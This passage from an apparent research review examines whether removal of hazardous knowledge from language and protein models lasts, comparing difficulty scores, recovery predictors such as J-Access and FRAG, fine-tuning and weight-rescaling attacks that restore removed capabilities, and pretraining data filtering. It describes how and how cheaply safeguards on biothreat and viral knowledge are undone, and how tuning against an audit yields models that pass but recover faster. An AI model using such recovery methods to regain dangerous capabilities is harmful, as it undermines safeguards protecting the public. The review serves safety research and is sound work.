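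The formula takes the absolute value of the average change, so the two changes for fact A cancel out and A gets the lowest possible score. That ranks A as harder to unlearn than B. The algorithm in the same paper takes the absolute value of each change before averaging, which ranks B as harder.

The algorithm seems closer to what gradient ascent would do. Fact A's probability changes steadily with the weight, so gradient ascent can lower it at once. Fact B's probability is at a peak, where the gradient is zero, so gradient ascent would not change the weight at first. But if the noise is small enough for slopes to matter more than curvature, the algorithm mostly measures the size of a gradient, which a program could calculate in one pass instead of 200. Feng and colleagues did not compare MRD with gradient size.

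Their theorem relates the MRD formula to curvature, meaning how sharply the log probability bends as the weights change, and implies that the score grows with the square of the noise level. However, when they raised their noise parameter from 1 to 4, the score stayed near 0.64 instead of growing sixteenfold, and they do not explain why.

Answer length probably also affects the score. The researchers list length normalisation among the score's improvements, but the formula sums over an answer's tokens without dividing by their number. In their comparison of groups of TOFU questions, the example for the group with the lowest average score (0.25) is a seven-word answer about a birthplace, while the example for the highest-scoring group (1.00) is an answer of two long sentences. Long answers may look easy to unlearn simply because they contain more tokens.

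Dividing by the log probability also inflates the score for tokens the model is almost sure of. If a token's probability falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, its log probability roughly doubles, from about −0.001 to −0.002, so the relative change is about 1. Fact B's probability fell further, from 37% to 33%, but its relative change was only 0.1. This may explain an inconsistency in the results. Feng and colleagues write that examples with a high initial probability have low scores and resist unlearning, but in their table the average score is 0.77 for high-probability examples and 0.35 for low-probability ones.

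The researchers tested the MRD score on ten random examples from TOFU and ten from WMDP, unlearning each one separately with several methods. They report that examples with lower MRD needed more updates, and that the same examples were generally slow to unlearn across methods. An example counted as forgotten once the model reproduced it less well than it had originally reproduced the average example. A well-memorised example starts further above that threshold, so its initial loss alone might have predicted the number of updates.

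The researchers also used MRD to set how often each example came up during unlearning, favouring the easy ones. On TOFU, this raised their combined score for forgetting by 1.12% on average and the score for retained knowledge by 2.72%. A rough score can help prioritise examples even if it isn't accurate enough to predict the result.

### Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty

In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues study how a model produces an answer by finding its circuit, the set of connections between the model's components that matter most for a particular output. To estimate how much a connection matters, they use gradients to approximate how the output would change if the connection's signal were replaced, for instance by the signal from an altered prompt. They record each circuit as a list of ones and zeros, with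 a one for every connection in the circuit.

Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD) compares an example's circuit with two anchors. To build them, the researchers adapted Fan and colleagues' search to find examples whose loss rose most after unlearning and examples whose loss stayed lowest. They repeated the search with five random seeds, kept the examples that came up every time, and extracted the circuits for the easy group and the hard group from the original model. If s_E and s_H are the similarities of an example's circuit to the easy and hard anchors, the score is

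CUD(x) = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H))

An example with similarities of 0.9 to the easy anchor and 0.6 to the hard one scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2, on a scale where 1 is hardest. The calculation needs the weights, the retain set and several unlearning runs. The compute required grows in proportion to the size of the forget set and of the model, and Cheng and colleagues recommend the calculation only for analysis before unlearning, not for repeated use during it.

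They used the scores to build an easy and a hard forget set from TOFU, and compared both with the benchmark's standard forget set. The table shows how much of the correct answers' wording was missing from the model's replies after unlearning, so a higher figure means more forgetting.

| Method | Easy set | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
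| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |

The hard set was the hardest to remove with every method, and removing it did slightly more damage to other knowledge. This is better evidence than there is for MRD, because the search for anchors used only the gradient-difference loss, yet the anchors also separated the sets under three other methods. Scores computed with UNDIAL's loss instead had a correlation of 0.76 with the original scores.

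However, some of the gap may come from how the easy and hard sets were chosen. The researchers picked the anchor examples based on how those examples responded to unlearning, and they do not report excluding them from the two sets. They also give a single starting score of 22.0 rather than one for each set, so the model may have known the easy examples less well to begin with.

Cheng and colleagues checked whether example length or topic could explain the CUD scores. CUD had almost no correlation with length (−0.02), and the most common words in the easy and hard groups did not suggest different topics. But the most common word pairs are mostly authors' names, such as Kalkidan Abera in the hard group and Hsiao Yun-Hwa in the easy one. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so CUD may partly be distinguishing between authors rather than between facts.

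The circuits for easy examples relied more on a small set of frequently used connections in the early and middle layers, while those for hard examples used a more varied set, including more connections close to the output. The researchers link this difference to redundant storage, but they did not alter the circuits to test whether this made examples easier to unlearn.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two scores on TOFU, after converting MRD so that a higher number meant harder for both. The correlation was −0.27, so examples that one score rates as hard are, if anything, rated slightly easier by the other. The researchers conclude that the scores measure different things, which is possible because one was tested on the number of updates and the other on the wording that remained. But a developer who wants to know which TOFU facts will be hard to remove would get conflicting answers from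 the two scores, even though the inventors of both report success on TOFU.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026), a later study by two of the same researchers, finds that the loss is less smooth along paths through weight space for the hard set than for the easy one. It takes the CUD sets as the true measure of difficulty, so it isn't an independent check of CUD.

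### What counts as a prediction

A prediction has to be made before the removal it predicts. It should specify the removal method and how the result will be measured, and it should not depend on earlier attempts to remove the same examples. It should also be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as the model's initial loss on the examples or how often they appear in the training data. For dangerous knowledge, it should predict how easily the knowledge returns with further training. None of the four approaches meets all of these conditions.

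| Approach | Access needed | Unlearning needed first | Main test | Outcome | Simple scores it beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case search | Weights and training data | Yes, about 20 rounds | Image classifiers, nine methods | Images still labelled correctly after unlearning | None (random sets only) |
| Privacy loss | Training checkpoints | No | Two image datasets, two types of network | Time to match a retrained model | Gradient size, confidence, error |
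| MRD | Weights | No | 20 examples from TOFU and WMDP | Updates until suppressed | None tested |
| CUD | Weights, forget and retain sets | Yes, with five seeds | TOFU and film recommendations | Suppression | None tested |

Evidence is mixed on whether difficulty scores carry over to new unlearning methods. MRD and CUD both gave fairly consistent rankings across several methods. Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024), in *Instance-Level Difficulty*, reported four factors that make an example hard to unlearn whatever the algorithm, though Cheng and colleagues object that these can be observed only after unlearning. But Gupta and colleagues found that the facts that leaked after one method barely helped predict which would leak after another, and Shah and colleagues found that connectedness predicted more leakage with one method and less with another. Perhaps the same answers are slow to suppress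 across methods, but the knowledge that remains in the model differs. The tests of MRD and CUD asked models for the answers directly, while Gupta and colleagues attacked the models to get them.

Difficulty scores have been tested less on new models and subjects. MRD and privacy losses have no anchors to fit, so a developer can compute them for any model. But the developer would need some completed removals for comparison to know what value means "too hard" on that model. Cheng and colleagues do not report using anchors from one dataset to score examples from another. Su and colleagues tested their predictor of collateral damage more rigorously, using held-out subjects and comparing it with a simple distance between texts.

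The missing baselines are a more basic problem. If a model's initial loss on a fact predicts difficulty as well as CUD does, there is no reason to extract thousands of circuits. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for another score, J-Access, but computes that score after unlearning.

Suppression is also the wrong outcome for a safety plan to predict, because the prediction could be misleading. A score that predicted suppression perfectly would have rated the exact wording of the MUSE news articles as easy to remove with NPO, even though brief fine-tuning brought most of it back. None of the researchers behind these scores ran the better test, which is to score a large set of facts, put them through Deeb and Roger's retraining test, and check whether the scores predict which held-out facts return. Initial loss and frequency could be compared as predictors in the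 same experiment.

### From examples to a capability

Even accurate scores for every example would not add up to a score for a capability. In the earlier example of ten documents that state the same fact, each document's memorisation score is about 0.01. The ten scores add up to 0.12, but removing all ten lowers the model's chance of knowing the fact by 0.97.

Sepahvand and colleagues calculated a theoretical limit for whole forget sets, but it was about the same for sets that took clearly different times to unlearn. Averaging the single-image scores ranked the sets correctly, though the differences began to disappear in sets of 10,000 images, probably because the averages of large sets are more alike. They consider a good theory for groups an open problem.

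An average also ignores how a capability depends on its parts. Suppose a developer tries to remove ten facts from a model, and each independently has a 20% chance of surviving. If a dangerous task requires all ten, the chance that the model can still do it is about one in ten million. If any one is enough, the chance is 89%. The scores for the individual facts are the same in both cases, so the developer would also need to know whether the task requires all the facts or just one.

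Testing a difficulty score for whole capabilities would require removal results from many capabilities, not just many examples. TOFU's 4,000 questions all cover the same kind of fact about invented authors. WMDP covers real hazards but only three subjects, so a score would rank them correctly by chance one time in six.

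## Signs of later recovery in a model already treated

A developer who has already tried to remove a capability can examine the treated model for signs that the capability will come back. This forecast is weaker than a difficulty score because it requires one removal first. But researchers have tested it against recovery, the outcome that matters for safety. They score a treated model, fine-tune it, and check whether the score predicted how much of the capability returned and how fast.

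### Reading words from the middle of a network

*Measure, Don't Optimize* tests whether the amount of knowledge left in a treated model's hidden representations predicts recovery. Its score, J-Access, depends on translating representations from the middle layers into words. The simplest translation method, the logit lens, applies the model's last step to a middle layer's representation as if it came from the final layer. This works only if both layers encode information in the same way, which may not be true after unlearning. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), the logit lens failed to find the forgotten knowledge in models whose representations the treatment had altered, but fine-tuning on a few relevant examples fully restored it.

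J-Access uses the Jacobian lens instead, which first estimates what the later layers would do to the representation. For each layer ℓ, it takes an average over ordinary text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_T / ∂h_ℓ

h_ℓ is the representation at layer ℓ, and h_T is the representation at a later target layer. The derivative measures how much each number in h_T changes when a number in h_ℓ changes slightly. Multiplying h_ℓ by J_ℓ therefore estimates what h_ℓ contributes to the later layer. The model's last step then turns that estimate into a score for every token.

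The researchers asked treated TOFU models questions that point to a forgotten author without naming them. They counted the author as accessible if any part of the name ranked among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the layers they examined. They left out questions where the model gave the name in its reply, since ordinary tests catch those. If A is the share of the remaining questions with an accessible author, then

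J-Access = (A_treated − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

Suppose authors are accessible on 60% of questions in the original model, 20% in the retrained reference (some names are easy to guess) and 48% in the treated model. J-Access is then (48 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 0.7, so the treatment has closed 30% of the gap between the original model and the reference.

That is close to the typical result. The audit covered 398 public models treated with eight methods, and 85% of them had more access to the forgotten authors than the reference did. The median score was 0.69. Two methods train models to reply "I don't know". One had a median of 1.00, the score of an untreated model, and the other had 0.59. The median for NPO was 0.00. Scores also varied widely between models treated with the same method at different settings.

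The lens might be detecting something other than stored knowledge, so the researchers compared J-Access with a measure that doesn't rely on translation into words. This measure, from *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026), involves copying hidden representations from one model into another, one layer at a time. Copying from the reference into the original model lowers the probability of the right answer wherever the original holds knowledge that the reference lacks. Copying from the treated model should lower it just as much if the knowledge is gone, and not at all if it is intact. If the reference lowers the log probability by 2.0 at some layer and the treated model lowers it by 0.5, the treated model scores 0.25 at that layer. The depth score averages these ratios, giving more weight to layers where the reference had more effect. In a check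 at three sizes from one to eight billion weights, models that had never seen half of the forgotten authors scored between 0.46 and 0.50. J-Access and the depth score had a rank correlation of −0.72, so models with more accessible names generally had shallower removal.

### How well J-Access predicts recovery

To test the forecast, the researchers fine-tuned some of the treated models on questions about some of the forgotten authors, then asked about the others, much as Deeb and Roger had done. An answer counted as revived if it regained at least half of the original model's overlap with the correct wording. The researchers then subtracted the reference model's revival rate after the same fine-tuning, to exclude anything the fine-tuning itself had taught.

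| Outcome compared with J-Access | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of answers revived | +0.35 |
| Share revived, allowing for forget quality and general usefulness | +0.33 |
| Share revived, among models treated with the same method | +0.45 |
| The same, with J-Access also counting words from the answers | +0.71 |
| Training steps needed for recovery | −0.70 |

J-Access predicts the speed of recovery better than its extent. It also predicts recovery among models treated with the same method, so it does more than identify the weaker methods. Its forecasts are poorest for models that passed the behavioural test for forgetting, where the correlation was only +0.18. Developers would most want forecasts for these models because they are the ones they would consider releasing.

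J-Access barely predicts which individual facts will return. The preregistered version identified them with an AUC of 0.504, which is no better than guessing. The probability that the treated model gave to the right answer did slightly better, at 0.582, and adding J-Access to the simpler predictors improved them by only 0.0002. The researchers suspect that unlearning mostly blocks a route shared by many facts. Fine-tuning on a few authors would then reopen the route for all of those facts, and which answers came back would depend on the details of the fine-tuning. They did not test this, but it would explain why a single score can describe a whole model without predicting which facts return.

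J-Access and the depth score both need a retrained reference model, which makes them hard to use on hazardous knowledge from pretraining. Nobody has shown that J-Access predicts the recovery of such knowledge.

### What happens when developers train against the audit

If accessible knowledge returns faster, making it less accessible might slow its return. The researchers tried this by adding a penalty on accessibility to the unlearning objective, at three strengths with three random seeds each. The table compares the results with two ordinary runs of gradient difference, one that removed knowledge deeply according to the depth score and one that did not.

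| Treatment | J-Access | Depth score | General usefulness | Answers revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 28.3% |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 34.7% |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 80.0% |

The penalty lowered J-Access, left the depth score roughly unchanged, and made the capability easier to recover. Training had kept the names out of the lens's top ten without removing what fine-tuning could revive. The change in J-Access was modest, and other penalties might behave differently, but a developer who tuned a treatment until it passed this audit would have ended up with a less secure model despite its better score.

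The depth score looks like the better guide in this small comparison. The run without the penalty and the shallow run have nearly the same J-Access, but 28% of answers came back in one and 80% in the other, and only the depth score distinguishes them. That may be partly because neither run was trained against the depth score, so the experiment can't show whether it would be any more reliable than J-Access as a training target.

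### Which weights moved

Other predictors are based on how unlearning changed the weights. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers whose accuracy on forgotten images could climb from about 50% to nearly 100% after fine-tuning on the retain set alone. They found that models whose weights were further from the original resisted this recovery better. The idea may also apply to language models. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) found that when retraining easily reversed the unlearning, the unlearned model's internal representations barely differed from the original's.

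The distance an update moves the weights is a poor guide, though, because a large update can remove almost nothing. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) showed this by adding random noise to a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The noise moved the weights almost as far as the paper's own unlearning method did, and accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP did not rise after fine-tuning. The model looked robust by both signs, but its accuracy before fine-tuning was 56.2%, against 58.3% for the untouched model, so there was almost no lost accuracy to recover.

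Their alternative, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), measures where the update fell. Each weight W multiplies one input. Let x_f be the typical strength of that input on forget-set text and x_r its strength on retain-set text. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the importance of the weight to each set is

F = |W| · x_f / x_r and R = |W| · x_r / x_f

If D lists the squared change in every weight, then

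FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

In an example with two weights of size 1, the first has an input of strength 4 on forget-set text and 1 on retain-set text, and the second has the reverse, so F is (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). An update that changes only the first weight scores about 0.94. One that changes both equally scores 0, however large it is. Real scores are much smaller. The researchers' method scores 0.092 on the Qwen model, and the noise scores 0.004.

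The score is based on the idea that fine-tuning changes a weight only in proportion to its input. If an attacker trains on retain-set text, weights whose inputs are inactive on that text hardly change, so any edit to them survives. The argument is weaker if the attacker also has forget-set examples, because those reactivate the inputs.

Chen and colleagues tested the score under that harder attack on 30 treated TOFU models with one or three billion weights. Recovery had a rank correlation of −0.78 with FRAG and −0.36 with distance. Six of the models were treated with their own method, FRP, which zeroes the weights that FRAG would favour. Without those six, they report correlations of −0.74 with FRAG and −0.10 with distance.

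The detailed results do not support the correlations reported for FRAG. The paper lists each model's score and recovery, and ranking the models without FRP by those numbers gives a correlation of about −0.3 at each size, where the paper reports −0.85 and −0.71. Rounding can't explain the gap, and the same calculation reproduces the paper's figures for distance. Most of the remaining correlation comes from the contrast between pruning, which zeroes selected weights, and methods that adjust all the weights a little. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG ranks the second group only coarsely. FRAG also gave the noise a higher score than RMU, although RMU, unlike the noise, had removed some capability.

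A third measure suggests that models changed more by unlearning can even recover more. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) uses the average squared gradient to estimate how sensitive the loss on forget-set text is to each weight, then measures how far unlearning shifts these sensitivities. Among 11 treated versions of Llama-3.1-8B, those with larger shifts tended to regain more WMDP accuracy after fine-tuning (a rank correlation of 0.65).

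The 11 models fall into three groups that explain much of this. Three had hardly changed, so they had no lost knowledge to regain. Five had lost hazardous knowledge but still handled general text as well as before, and they regained between 6 and 30 percentage points. The last three regained about one point at most, but unlearning had damaged them so badly that they did poorly at everything. A low recovery figure can therefore be interpreted only alongside the model's accuracy before the attack and its general ability. *Measure, Don't Optimize* gives no usefulness score for one of its best results, an RMU model that revived no answers, so the same caution applies to that result.

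### Using one attack to forecast another

A developer who keeps a model's weights private may worry less about fine-tuning than about prompt attacks that don't exist yet. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether attacks on a model's internals can predict how well prompt attacks succeed. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved eight versions from each run and added one public model, for a total of 65 models. They then ran five prompt attacks and six attacks that altered hidden representations or weights.

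On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a high estimate of what prompts might recover, but on five models the institute's attack recovered more.

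The estimate can be far too conservative to work as a prediction. On one of the best-preserved models, prompts raised accuracy from 26% to 28%, while fine-tuning raised it to 66%. Milder interventions, such as fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, tracked the success of prompts more closely. When the researchers used the results of four attacks to predict the worst prompt attack, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.83 if the four included attacks on model internals. The gain is small, and all 65 models descend from a single original, many of them as successive snapshots of the same run.

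For a developer who plans to publish the weights, the fine-tuning results are the ones to use for predicting whether the capability will return. The attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and they restored over 30 percentage points of accuracy in every model that had kept its general ability. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points.

### Why missing information does not guarantee slow recovery

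All of these scores measure traces of the old knowledge, on the assumption that a model without them would be slow to relearn it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that this assumption can fail completely.

In one example, the input x is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is x. The model outputs a · x, and the developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a to 1 and makes the model right every time. It recovers in a single step because the input already contains the answer.

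A variant shows that two models can have the same outputs but differ in how they learn. Let the output be a · b · x. If a = 0 and b = 1, one training step again solves the task, but if both are 0, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction and ordinary training changes neither. Both models output 0 for every input, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

Language models allow similar changes. Attention multiplies two sets of weights, called queries and keys, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every output the same but changes how the model responds to training. Rosati and colleagues tried this on a very small model that they had taught to classify news articles and then trained to forget two of the categories. The model needed 280 steps to relearn them, but only 25 after they multiplied the queries by 32 and divided the keys by 32. A model that had never learned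 the categories needed about 75, so the removal looked thorough before the rescaling and poor after it. They ran the test only once and did not rescale the untaught model, which might also have learned faster if they had.

Rosati and colleagues also rescaled two public 6.9-billion-weight models, one of them trained on data without hazardous biology. After the same fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 45.3% on new questions, or 54.0% with rescaling, against 60.0% for the unfiltered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. This goes further than their results, since a six-point gap remained and they never rescaled the unfiltered model to make it learn faster, although an attacker would choose the best scaling for whichever model was available.

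The proof rules out only those guarantees of slow recovery that rest entirely on how much information a released model contains. It doesn't show that removal is useless, and the researchers say that both unlearning and filtering can slow an attack. It also doesn't affect the argument that no prompt can extract what a model does not contain. Fast relearning doesn't always mean that removal failed, either. In the one-step example, a model that had never learned the task would learn it just as quickly, so the removal was complete but of little use.

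J-Access has the same limitation. Rescaling queries and keys changes neither the hidden representations nor what later layers do with them, so the score would stay the same while the speed of recovery changed. The score correlates with recovery speed in models from ordinary unlearning runs, but that correlation need not hold for a rescaled model.

### From one model to the next

For a model that already exists, a developer can usually run the attack instead of forecasting its result. Chen and colleagues' shortest attack took about 30 minutes on a one-billion-weight model and over an hour on a 14-billion-weight model, while FRAG took 25 seconds and four minutes respectively. The time saved matters to someone comparing hundreds of settings, but it is trivial for a developer deciding whether to commit to a safety plan.

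Testers have to vary the attack, because a single setting can be badly misleading. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning a three-billion-weight RMU model on the retain set barely changed how much forgotten text it could reproduce. Adding forget-set examples to the fine-tuning data raised its score from 0.03 before the attack to 0.81, where 1 means the model can complete an answer without being given any of it. On a smaller RMU model, doubling the learning rate raised the score after the attack from 0.05 to 0.46.

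A developer can probably learn more about the next model from a failure in such a trial than from a success. If several different methods are all undone within 16 steps, as they were for Che and colleagues, there is little reason to expect them to work on a successor. A success may not carry over to other models. Ataee and Triantafillou found that RMU hardly changed a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. In two Llama models it shifted the sensitivities more for the target than for neighbouring knowledge, though the difference was small in the one with eight billion weights (7.05% against 6.04%). In a fourth model it shifted them at least as much for neighbouring knowledge as for the target. Path dependence is another reason to doubt that a success will carry over, since the next model will have a different training history.

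None of these studies used a score from one base model to predict recovery in another. A developer with several generations of models could do so by treating the oldest, measuring how many steps recovery takes compared with a model that never had the capability, and recording a prediction for the next generation before treating it. The developer would also need to keep at least one audit out of the tuning, or the treatments might improve only at passing the audits. Even a good record over three or four generations would support forecasts only about a method and a broad capability. The item-level results for J-Access give no reason to think such a record would identify which particular facts are safe from recovery.

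## Filtering before training, and trials on smaller models

A developer who doubts that unlearning will last can leave the relevant material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the capability. This avoids the problem of traces left in the weights, but it requires a much earlier forecast. Developers can test and repeat unlearning quickly, whereas they must choose a filter before a long and expensive pretraining run. If the filter turns out to be inadequate, they must train again or find another safeguard. They need to predict how much weaker the full-size model will be at the filtered capability than an unfiltered one, and how easily somebody could close that gap.

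### Filtering out dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. To build the filter, they had a language model list the key terms in the 24,453 documents of the WMDP biology forget set. They then flagged every pretraining document that contained at least two of those terms, 8.42% of the total. A small classifier could return the harmless documents to the training data, but the strictest version of the filter skipped that step and discarded everything flagged. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

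The filtered models scored at about chance when they rated each possible answer separately, and the researchers found no loss of ability outside biology. They then fine-tuned the models on biothreat text for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for more than ten times as long as models treated after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also failed to restore the knowledge, which is good evidence that the filtered models had no hidden knowledge for general training to uncover. The same Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's representations of harmful text much as RMU does.

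Filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Filtering therefore does little to stop a model from using information it can look up, though a user with the same search tool could find that information without the model.

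Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic also filtered harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, which would leave about two thirds of the model's lead over guessing.

### Filtering single tokens

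Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text along with the dangerous sentences, and it misses dangerous sentences in documents that otherwise look harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical ability, as a stand-in for a dangerous capability, while keeping biology. They labelled a sample of text using features inside an existing model that respond to medical content, then trained a small classifier on those labels. During pretraining, they either kept the medical tokens in the input without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker. For the same loss of medical ability, both methods reduced biology ability less than discarding whole documents did.

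To see how the effect changes with size, they trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and calculated a compute slowdown in three steps:

1. Plot the loss of the unfiltered models on medical text against the compute used to train them, with both axes on logarithmic scales.
2. Find the point on that line where an unfiltered model would have the same loss as a given filtered model.
3. Divide the compute used for the filtered model by the compute at that point.

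The slowdown grew with model size. In the largest model, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for replacing tokens. An unfiltered model could therefore match the medical loss of the largest model trained with replaced tokens using less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

The second figure is less certain than the first. Each model's training data is proportional to its size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the size, and the largest model would have used about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series, so the figure seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained.

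The 7,000-fold figure also doesn't measure how much harder it is to relearn medicine. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one, the model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model treated with RMU, and the model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering had a much larger advantage over unlearning. The two teams used different subjects, filters and tests of recovery, so a developer can't assume that a filter's advantage in one field will hold in another.

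### The protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from text. Developers often publish their weights, and someone could use the models to help design a dangerous virus. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained these models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the sequences.

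Filtering made the models worse at predicting missing amino acids in viral proteins, and the effect grew with each increase in model size. It hardly changed their performance on other proteins. On a second task, predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the unfiltered models' correlation with laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest, while the filtered models' correlation rose by only 0.071, so the gap widened. Predicting the effect of filtering on a full-size model therefore depends partly on predicting what the model would have learned without it.

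Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), or $47 to $79 of rented computing. The model had recovered after about 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, at most 0.4% of the pretraining total. Some capability may also remain without retraining. Scale AI, describing its joint research on open biological models, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered models such as Evo 2.

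### What could explain the difference in durability

"Resists 10,000 steps" and "costs $80 to reverse" describe attacks of about the same size, though they sound like opposite results. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-weight model on 305 million tokens takes about 13 exaFLOPs. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of O'Brien and colleagues' attack would cost about $50, and they treat one run as enough to reverse the filter. O'Brien and colleagues present it as the limit of what they tested, so full recovery may cost somewhat more, but the computing is cheap either way.

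The larger difference is probably in the recovery material. Most of the viral proteins are in public databases, already in the form the model needs. Text about biological threats is harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 to create the WMDP datasets and tests, and suggest that data could become the main obstacle for an attacker. They acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort put into such a dataset affects the results of fine-tuning on it. If a rough collection of papers works nearly as well as an expert one, the obstacle is much smaller.

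The compute needed to undo filtering also depends on how much the attacker wants to recover. In the 650-million-weight protein model, it took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs to recover performance on viruses that infect bacteria, together with unclassified ones, but only 1.2 to 1.7 for the pathogens of greatest concern and at most 0.6 for influenza A. An estimate for restoring everything the filter removed can therefore far exceed the compute needed by an attacker interested in one virus.

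Overlap between the removed and permitted data may explain another difference between the two experiments. Fine-tuning the largest filtered protein model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins raised its score on viral mutations enough to close 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. The filter had evidently suppressed, in part, a general skill that the model could learn from permitted data. Training on the Wikipedia text in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment produced no comparable gain in knowledge of biological threats, which depends more on particular facts.

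O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and tendencies. Filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data. It has been less reliable against toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, neither of which requires specialised facts. This distinction fits the results so far, but nobody has varied these properties one at a time. An experiment could do so by filtering several subjects from the same model's training data and attacking each with the same amount of text, then repeating the attacks with lower-quality text.

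### Designing models for removal

Filtering depends on labels, and the model can still learn from any documents the filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with selective gradient masking, the method that Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. Text labelled as being about the unwanted subject changes only the weights reserved for that subject, and the developer sets those weights to zero after training.

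Because the reserved weights become specialised, they also absorb much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on the subject. In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so only 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the other weights. Leakage fell steadily as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million weights, though even the largest model is tiny.

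They also removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. The table shows how much biology text this took.

| Treatment | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
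| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking matched the strict filter without discarding the three neighbouring subjects, but it needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. Its advantage over the weaker filter is doubtful, because the masked model was slightly worse at everything from the start. When the researchers compared it with a less-trained filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned biology at similar rates in the later stages.

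Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use a separate module for each of several subjects, so a developer can switch virology on for a trusted laboratory and off for everyone else. They trained an 800-million-weight model with half of the data unlabelled. With the modules off, its loss on the unwanted subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model's loss matched that of an ordinary model 85% of the way through. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied related methods to models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning, but neither experiment covers pretraining.

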